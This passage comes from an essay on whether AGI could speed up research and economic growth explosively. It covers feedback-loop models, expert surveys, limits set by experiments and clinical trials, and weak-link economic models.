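If continued, the same calculation reaches infinity less than two months after progress becomes ten times faster, which cannot be right. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while developers can now spend three months or more training a leading AI model. They can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

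Ord argues that models of this kind neglect the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop. If each generation of AI needs at least a month to produce the next, progress cannot become infinitely fast in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. In one of Ord's examples, dS/dt equals S multiplied by the logarithm of S, so the growth rate keeps rising without reaching a singularity.

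An explosion in AI would not automatically speed up every other technology. In the six-year simulation, AI does 5% of research outside software and chips, so a tenfold increase in AI labour eventually raises the general level of technology by only about 4%. If AI did all of that research, the same increase would roughly double the level of technology. The effect on medicine or materials therefore depends mostly on how much of the research in those fields AI can do. If people still had to do nearly all of it, even a powerful feedback loop between software and chips would help those fields little.

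### Why Intel did not run away

Computers have helped to design computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* takes this objection from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who made it in 2010. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips make those computers faster, so they can run better simulations and take over more of the design work. Naam counts large companies like this as superhuman intelligences that improve themselves. Yet by 2010 Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all growing more slowly in percentage terms than before, and Intel's growth had slowed too.

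Vinding adds that every company depends on the rest of the economy. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon limit progress. Vinding therefore considers the question of whether intelligence can grow explosively equivalent to whether the economy can, and recent economic growth gives some reason to doubt it.

This history is a good test of the condition because the required share is lowest in chip research. If design software did even a fifth of Intel's research, the condition implies that chip progress should have run away long ago, but it did not.

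Part of the reason is that human labour did not grow with the other inputs. 80,000 Hours points out that when output doubles, an economy can reinvest it in machines but not in twice as many workers. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew about 7.5% a year while the computing power of a chip grew about 41% a year. Better chips helped engineers but did not increase their number. Chan and colleagues write that AI, by contrast, could replace people in a growing share of research, so each advance would speed up more of the process.

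Past estimates also include whatever help computers gave. Suppose design software did half the work of chip research throughout those decades. If economists measured only human effort, they credited people with the software's contribution, which made new ideas look easier to find than they were. Correcting for this would raise βH from 0.2 to 0.6, so machines would have to do 60% of the work to reach the threshold. Since they already did 50%, they would have to take over another 10 percentage points, which is a fifth of the work that people still did. The 20% in the condition is therefore best read as a fifth of the research that still needs people, excluding work already done by design software.

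Naam's objection still has some merit. When software took over part of chip design, engineers moved on to problems it could not handle, and those problems then determined how fast chip design advanced. The same may happen with AI, although Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Slow economic growth over the past century is weaker evidence against an explosion. 80,000 Hours attributes the steady growth rate to population no longer rising in line with output, a limit that AI workers would remove.

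### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers take the software loop seriously, but many doubt that it would be explosive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least eleven did both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

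Most interviewees expected a gradual path. Seventeen described AI that first helps with coding, then works more independently and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in judging ideas, since AI can already generate many.

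Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Several interviewees attributed this difference to where they work. Company researchers see unreleased progress directly, but their employers also have a commercial reason to expect a great deal from AI. Academic culture rewards scepticism, and one interviewee said that those who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

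The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and recruited some of the 25 participants through personal contacts. They held the interviews before AI did as much of the research as it does now, so some participants may have changed their minds.

In the same summer, METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress meant growth in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median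 superforecaster 8%.

The forecasters then supposed that AI could outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasters' estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 as rising to 18% in this case, but that figure is the superforecasters'. The experts' estimate barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%, so both groups still thought the acceleration was unlikely. The experts did consider it more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

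These medians are fragile because there were so few participants, and on several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Bengio and colleagues also stress that there is little empirical evidence about what happens when AI automates AI research.

The two groups disagreed much more about what faster AI progress would do to the rest of the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were more doubtful, partly because they expected technical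 and physical barriers to slow its effects.

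## What experiments and waiting times do to the speed-up

The growth models described so far measure research by the amount of thinking that goes into it. But a biologist also has to grow cells, get time on a microscope and wait to see whether treated mice outlive untreated ones. How much a field would speed up depends on how much of its work is thinking, and on how much of the rest AI can shorten or avoid.

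### What research needs besides thinking

Besides thinking, research uses at least four inputs. Physical work includes handling samples, building apparatus and looking after animals. Equipment ranges from pipettes to particle accelerators. Data are the observations available to researchers. Serial time is waiting that neither extra workers nor faster thinking can shorten, such as the five years it takes to learn how many patients survive five years after treatment.

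AGI would supply thinking directly. It could also ease shortages of physical work, equipment and data by controlling laboratory robots, designing cheaper instruments and choosing what to measure. If an experiment takes five years, AGI cannot make that time pass faster, although it might find a way to answer the question without waiting that long. Fields would speed up by different amounts because they need these inputs in very different proportions.

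In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land. He asks what its marginal returns are, meaning how much extra progress comes from adding more intelligence while other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

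Some limits would remain even if resources were plentiful. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead. Laws and ethics also restrict what researchers may do to people.

Amodei expects many limits to loosen with time. At first, AI might have to wait for the same animal experiments as human researchers do. Later, it might develop tests on cells that replace those experiments. A field's speed-up factor, which is how many times faster it progresses than today, would then start low and rise.

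### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, or about ten times the usual pace. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and can direct laboratory work. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

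One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than a long search. Another is that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. CRISPR was once one of many curious facts about bacteria, and most of the others did not lead to a comparable tool. A cleverer biologist might have picked it out by reasoning alone, or might have had to test hundreds of candidates in the laboratory, in which case experiments would still have limited the speed of discovery.

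Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. Both 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are a hundredfold speed-up, but ten years leave time for ten successive rounds of year-long experiments instead of one. Researchers can run many experiments side by side, but they need the results of one round to plan the next, so to fit a century of progress into a single year they would have to get a great deal right the first time.

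### Estimates for biomedical research

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided a research project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval, running experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the paper and publishing it. They counted running experiments as physical and the other eight as cognitive. They then collected 20 speed-up factors from 16 publications.

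Most of these factors were either below 3 or well above 10. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the lower group to estimate that the AI of early 2025 could make both cognitive and physical tasks about twice as fast once researchers adopted it widely. They used the higher group, which came from highly automated work on particular tasks, to estimate that future AI could make cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster.

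Suppose a project is half thinking and half laboratory work. At the upper estimates, the thinking shrinks from 50% of the original project time to 0.5%, and the laboratory work shrinks from 50% to 2%. The project then takes 2.5% of the original time, so it goes 40 times faster.

Suppose that 40% of the project is thinking, 50% is laboratory work and 10% is waiting for cells to grow, which nobody can shorten. If thinking goes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, the new total is 0.4% + 2% + 10%, or 12.4% of the original time. The whole project goes only about eight times faster.

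The table compares these projects with two others. The third row, a three-year project with three months of fixed waiting, is an example from Hebenstreit and colleagues.

| Thinking | Laboratory work | Fixed waiting | Speed-up if AI speeds up only thinking | Speed-up if AI speeds up both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None | 2 | 40 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.7 | 8 |
| 67% | 25% | 8% | 3 | 10 |
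| 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

If laboratory work stays at human speed, even the first project goes only twice as fast. If AI speeds up both the thinking and the laboratory work, waiting takes up most of the remaining time. In the three-year project, waiting's share of the total time rises from 8% to 83%. More intelligence then adds very little. In the project with 10% fixed waiting, making the thinking a million times faster instead of 100 times would raise the overall speed-up from 8.1 to 8.3, while halving the wait would raise it to 13.5. Economists apply similar arithmetic to whole economies, where tasks that stay slow can hold back everything else.

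The upper estimates are less reliable than the arithmetic. One of the physical speed-ups came from a robotic system that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. Such systems save time mainly by handling many samples at once and working around the clock. The chemical reactions take as long as before, so a chemist who needs each result before choosing the next experiment would gain much less. One of the cognitive speed-ups came from a system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for a human editor. That is weak evidence of how fast AI could produce a good hypothesis.

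Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how well the upper estimates would apply to a project they had led. The projects had lasted six years on average, and cognitive tasks took up 73% of that time. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven doubted that experiments could run 25 times faster. They were more open to a hundredfold speed-up in paperwork. Four of seven found it plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for writing papers.

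Eight experts are too few to represent a profession, and some of their doubts are about whether AI can do the thinking at all. AGI, if it arrives, can by definition generate hypotheses and design experiments, though not necessarily a hundred times faster than people. Even if the experts are right, the overall speed-up shrinks less than one might expect. If thinking goes only 10 times faster and laboratory work only 5 times faster, the project with 10% fixed waiting would still go about four times faster, compared with eight times at the upper estimates.

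Other reasons to doubt the speed-up would remain even with AGI. One expert pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that a study of effects after three months lasts at least three months. All eight experts considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

### Mathematics and drug development in late 2026

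Pure mathematics needs little besides thinking and computers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as roughly 17 million lines of code. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the proof the next day.

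This was one of several such results within months. Genewein and colleagues also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. People may take longer to absorb such results than computers take to check them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper to explain it, so mathematicians could be confident that it was correct before they understood it.

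Drug development has moved much more slowly, even where AI did well. The biotechnology company Insilico used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to find the protein it targets. According to AJMC, a health-care journal, Insilico identified the drug candidate in 18 months and finished the first small tests in people 30 months after the search began.

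In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The company's planned dates, which Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, put approval three to four years away as of late 2026. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said AI usually speeds up the work until there is a drug candidate, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

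| Stage | Planned dates | Months | What mainly sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | The number of hospitals and willing patients |
| Following the last patients and getting first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | A year of treatment for each patient |
| Applying for approval | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 | Analysis and paperwork |
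| Waiting for the regulator's decision | March to September 2030 | 6 | Rules and the reviewers' workload |

Only about one of these four years is serial time, because the trial follows each patient for 52 weeks. That year limits the speed-up to a factor of four, however fast everything else becomes. Recruitment takes up more than half of the schedule. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so each would enrol one patient every four months on average. With ten times as many sites, recruitment might take less than three months and the whole schedule about two years, if the company could find enough patients.

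The gains from AI also look smaller over the drug's whole history. Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come nearly eleven years later. Insilico took 18 months to reach a drug candidate, while Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a usual time of at least five to six years. If this stage had taken the usual time, the whole process might have taken about 15 years. Making the first stage more than three times as fast would therefore make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast.

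More thinking could not have replaced the Phase 3 trial, because the necessary data did not exist. In the previous trial, 18 of the 71 patients took 60 mg of the drug once a day. Insilico Medicine reports that their lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks. That result is encouraging, but 12 weeks of data from 18 people cannot show how well the drug works over a year or whether it has rare side effects.

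The claim that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade is about the average across fields, so it could hold even if medicine advanced slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that enough progress in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for none at all in medicine. Someone who hopes that AGI will cure a disease soon can therefore take little reassurance from the claim.

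MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for experiments and equipment. They suppose that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort instead of a thousandfold one. Even their cautious case has a far larger increase, of ten million-fold. But raising the required effort accounts for experiments and waiting only if more thinking can substitute for them.

### How AI could get round the delays

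Better-designed experiments would reduce the number of rounds of testing. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments became the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Suppose chemists now need ten rounds of three months each to find a good compound, and AI needs only three rounds. The search would take nine months instead of thirty. Each round would still last three months, and Amodei thinks some rounds are unavoidable because researchers cannot deduce everything by logic.

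Simulation could remove both the laboratory work and the waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues left it out of their estimates because they considered only faster versions of existing methods, so biomedical research could speed up more than they calculate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. However, researchers first need measurements to build a simulation and test its accuracy. Cells are especially difficult to simulate, because predicting their behaviour takes comprehensive data on how they respond to disturbances. Collecting those data takes laboratory time, and a drug that works in a simulation still needs testing in people.

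AI could also search decades of old trials and patient records for patterns that nobody had time to look for, which would save researchers the time needed to collect similar data again. But no archive contains the five-year effects of a molecule designed last year, and published records often omit failed experiments and details of the methods used.

Parallel trials remove the time projects spend waiting their turn. Testing a hundred drugs for a year each would take a century if researchers tested them one after another, but only a year if they tested them all at once. A field can therefore speed up more than any single project in it. If each project went eight times faster and the field ran ten times as many at once, it would complete 80 times as many projects a year. That would take far more laboratories, equipment and patients, although robots might eventually do much of the laboratory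 work. Parallel trials do not shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last. Amodei thinks many major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another.

Changes to rules and procedures could remove administrative waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. Almost all of that time is waiting, so faster reviewing would help little unless journals also changed how they organise peer review. Amodei notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months and argues that about two would have been enough. He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a very large trial. If AI designed drugs with larger effects, smaller trials might be enough.

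Companies can sometimes skip a stage of testing. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, Insilico planned to take rentosertib to Phase 3 in China without a Phase 2b trial, which would normally test the drug in more patients first. This saves the time of one trial, but the company has to start a larger one with less evidence that the drug works.

If a drug has a side effect that takes five years to appear, changing the rules will not reveal it any sooner. A regulator can only decide whether to let people take the drug before then. The problem is greatest for anti-ageing drugs, because ageing happens over decades. Amodei thinks that medicine might double the human lifespan within five to ten years of powerful AI, but that it might not be possible to confirm this in that time.

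## The objection that unautomated tasks and slow adoption hold everything back

A clinical trial that lasts a year limits how fast a drug can reach patients. Many economists expect a similar limit for whole economies. They argue that even if AI did most tasks almost for free, the tasks it could not do would hold down total output. A task that stays slow or scarce and limits output however abundant everything else becomes is called a weak link.

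The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this objection in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well raise growth eventually, but argues that weak links, such as tasks that people must still do, would delay this. Jones now works for Anthropic, but according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation, the company first made contact when the essay was already in proofs.

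### How much a few scarce tasks can hold back

In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Jones (2026) describes a chain with 20 links. Making 17 of them unbreakable may achieve little, because the chain still breaks at the weakest of the other three.

A shortage in an economy is less limiting than a weak link in a chain, because people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. A restaurant that is short of cooks can buy more ready-prepared food. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is zero, tasks combine only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. When σ is below 1, no amount of some tasks can fully make up for a lack of the others.

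Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks in a standard formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i. (For simplicity, this version gives all tasks equal weight.) When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task that becomes unlimited adds zero to the sum instead of infinity. In a competitive economy, each task's share of the sum equals its share of spending. If tasks with a share s of spending become unlimited, the sum therefore shrinks to 1−s of its old value, and output rises by a factor of

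(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, this is simply 1/(1−s). The table gives the factor for several values of σ, assuming that nothing else changes.

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of US output) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| A third of all tasks | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |

Free and unlimited software would thus make the United States at most about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI might take over half of the work people do, or about a third of the economy. With their σ of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports a similar calculation from Jones's essay, in which replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up 50% of inputs, raises GDP by 19%. That result corresponds to a σ of 0.2.

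These results are very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.75, making half of all tasks unlimited would raise output eightfold. Jones and Tonetti choose a low value because studies of how easily machines replace labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ because they also include the effect of moving whole tasks from people to machines.

They also point to spending on computers. If people could easily use cheap computing in place of other things, computers' share of income might have grown as they improved. Instead, their share of US private business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This is good evidence that cheap computing did not replace most other tasks, but weaker evidence about AGI, which could take over tasks that earlier computers could not do.

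### Weak links within research

The figures above are for total output, which can grow slowly even while technology advances quickly. The objection applies to faster technology as well as faster growth only if research has weak links of its own.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) argues that unautomated tasks do hold research back. His work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor suggests that progress in science and invention follows the harmonic average of people's productivity at different tasks, which is equivalent to setting σ to one half. If AI made researchers infinitely productive at half the tasks in cancer research, progress would therefore only double.

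Benjamin Jones gives the example of statistical software, which can analyse a million observations in seconds, a task that would take a lifetime by hand. Data analysis is a large part of what economists do, yet economics does not seem to advance ten times as fast as before. Jones concedes that nobody knows quite how to measure this. Economists still struggle to find the right concepts and to find methods that can settle important questions.

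By the same formula, AI would have to provide unlimited output on 90% of a field's research tasks to speed the field up tenfold if σ is 0.5, and on 99.5% if σ is 0.3. That is a demanding condition for the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects in biology.

How much unimproved stages hold research back depends heavily on how a model combines the stages. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into finding questions, generating ideas, producing designs and testing them, and multiplies the productivity of the four stages together. Oettl warns that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process, but under this formula, making one stage ten times as productive makes research as a whole ten times as productive, even if the other three don't improve. With a harmonic average of four equally important stages, the same improvement would raise research productivity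 by only 29%.

Benjamin Jones's estimate supports using the harmonic average, though it is based on research people did with earlier tools. Fields also differ in how many of their tasks AI can do. Oettl notes that software developers can test their work on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without a physical step, whereas the last stage of drug discovery and chip design is physical.

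### A slow future and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti first ask how much automation contributed to past growth. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and in private business as a whole, and judge how much of each task machines did in different decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines began doing 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

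Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but had never spread beyond the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Past growth therefore depended on moving more and more tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

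These figures are uncertain because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this reliance the key "weak link" in their results. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output pays for more research. In the slow scenario, machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950. In the fast scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Jones's slides from May 2026 have newer figures than the paper's March version:

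- In the slow scenario, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to about 3% late in the century. By 2060, income is 15% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth.
- In the fast scenario, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, by which time income is 3.2 times as high as with steady growth.

The figures for the slow scenario have changed little between versions. The projected gain by 2060 was 19% in January and 13% in March. The choice between the two scenarios matters far more, but it depends on whether AI will resemble past automation, which cannot be determined from past data.

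Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, and in the March version of the fast scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Yet in the slow scenario, the two cases look the same for about 75 years, so people could see decades of ordinary growth and still not know which one was coming.

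In an intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Even the slow scenario then leads to growth of 19% a year in the very long run. That figure depends heavily on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%.

Weak links can also make harm arrive sooner than benefits. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti about tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68% at first. The 68% figure fits a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, output would fall by only about 8%. The loss is still larger than the gain, which supports the warning in Jones's essay that someone could use AI to do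 great damage, for instance by hacking the financial system, long before AI made people much richer.

### The time people take to adopt technology

A task can also stay slow because people have not yet reorganised their work around a machine that can do it. Oettl describes how this happened with electricity, drawing on the economist Paul David. Factories had several storeys and a system of belts because a central steam engine drove all the machines. Owners who merely replaced the engine with electric motors gained little. The large gains came 30 to 40 years after the technology arrived, when companies built single-storey factories laid out for electric power.

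In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which are important but still "normal." They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They mention that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They also criticise people who point to a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, Kapoor and his co-authors would ask whether computer simulations or different regulatory procedures could make testing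 faster.

This is a strong argument about how soon new technologies would affect daily life, but it applies less directly to how soon someone would invent them. A laboratory can use AI to design batteries without waiting for every car maker to adopt AI. Slow adoption delays invention mainly where researchers learn from products in use, depend on revenue from them, or work in institutions that are themselves slow to change. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start, as later factories did with electric motors, although they still need permits and customers.

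Productivity statistics cannot yet show whether AI is a normal technology or the start of a much larger change, because the figures so far would fit either. Syverson (2026) finds it plausible that AI has begun to contribute to a recent acceleration in US productivity. A lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That gain would be substantial, but productivity grew faster between 1995 and 2004, at nearly 3% a year.

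### What the objection leaves out

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim of a century of progress in a decade is about the average across fields, so it could hold even if one field is slow. But if every field has a few research tasks that AI cannot do, average progress slows too.

The simple formula also assumes that people whose tasks are automated do nothing else. In practice, many would move to the remaining tasks. If labour is the only cost and the newcomers are as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s). With a σ of 0.3, making half of all tasks unlimited would then raise output 2.7-fold instead of 1.35-fold.

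The same correction makes a tenfold speed-up in research much easier to reach:

| σ | Share of tasks AI must make unlimited if nobody moves | Share if freed researchers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 99.99% | 84% |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because a programmer cannot run an animal laboratory without training and extra staff cannot shorten a five-year wait. Jones and Tonetti's simulations already let workers move to the remaining tasks, so this reply weakens the figures for software and cognitive labour but not the simulated scenarios.

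The simulations depend more on the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating x% of people's remaining tasks each year adds about x ÷ (1−σ) percentage points to yearly growth, as long as capital's share of income is stable. At the historical rate of 1.7% and a σ of 0.3, automation adds about 2.4 points, and people's remaining tasks halve every 41 years. If those tasks halved every five years instead, with σ still at 0.3, automation would add about 20 points, and growth would be explosive by many definitions.

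Davidson and colleagues' innovation network supports the same conclusion. It is also consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes once machines do the last remaining tasks.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) gives reasons to think their model makes automation too slow. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. The model also has no digital workers whose number could grow quickly, and it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than modeling them.

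### How long the last tasks would resist

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to them, predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The post forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to how soon robots can do general physical work. Energy and other physical limits would then replace human labour as the main weak links.

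*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that if computing power has an upper limit, a very high cost of automation can be enough for people to keep physical work. If computing power can grow without limit, at least one essential physical task must be impossible to automate at any cost, which is much harder to imagine than a task that can't be automated for decades.

Checking AI's work may be among the last tasks to be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the cost of human verification, more than the cost of automation, as the bottleneck to growth. Benjamin Jones explains why even a few errors matter: an AI model that scores 98% on an exam has done very well, but a rocket with faults in 2% of its systems may not fly. Computers can check a mathematical proof, but people still have to judge whether a business plan or a new theory of disease is any good.

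Evidence about the speed of automation differs by type of work. For the economy as a whole, the historical record supports Jones and Tonetti's view. Machines took over tasks at a rate of about 2% a year after 1950, and slightly more slowly after 2000, despite the spread of computers and the internet. Whole jobs have also lasted longer than experts expected. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists, but reading scans is only part of their work, and Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more.

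Some cognitive work is changing much faster. At Anthropic, AI's share of research and development rose to 26%, which means it took over about a quarter of the remaining work within months. The rate in Jones and Tonetti's history of American business was 1.7% a year. One AI company may be a poor guide to other employers, and Anthropic's staff still supervised the work.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If that gap closes, the historical rate will be a poor guide to the pace of research. Physical work may take longer to automate. Driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

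## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Even if AGI made better use of existing laboratories and factories, much faster research would eventually need more of them, along with more chips and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, suggest in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that progress in some technologies might not speed up until physical production does.

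Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Adding many more factories would achieve little, because there would be no workers to staff them.

In an industrial explosion, factories would build the robots that work in them, so output could grow as fast as machines can make more machines. Davidson and Hadshar picture a network of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to build another. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not.

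### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do the physical work at first, under AI direction. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them from moment to moment, while other systems reorganised whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and that better-run firms would produce about three times as much. They expect output to double as well when people who had lost office jobs took up manual ones. Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which they round down to 10.

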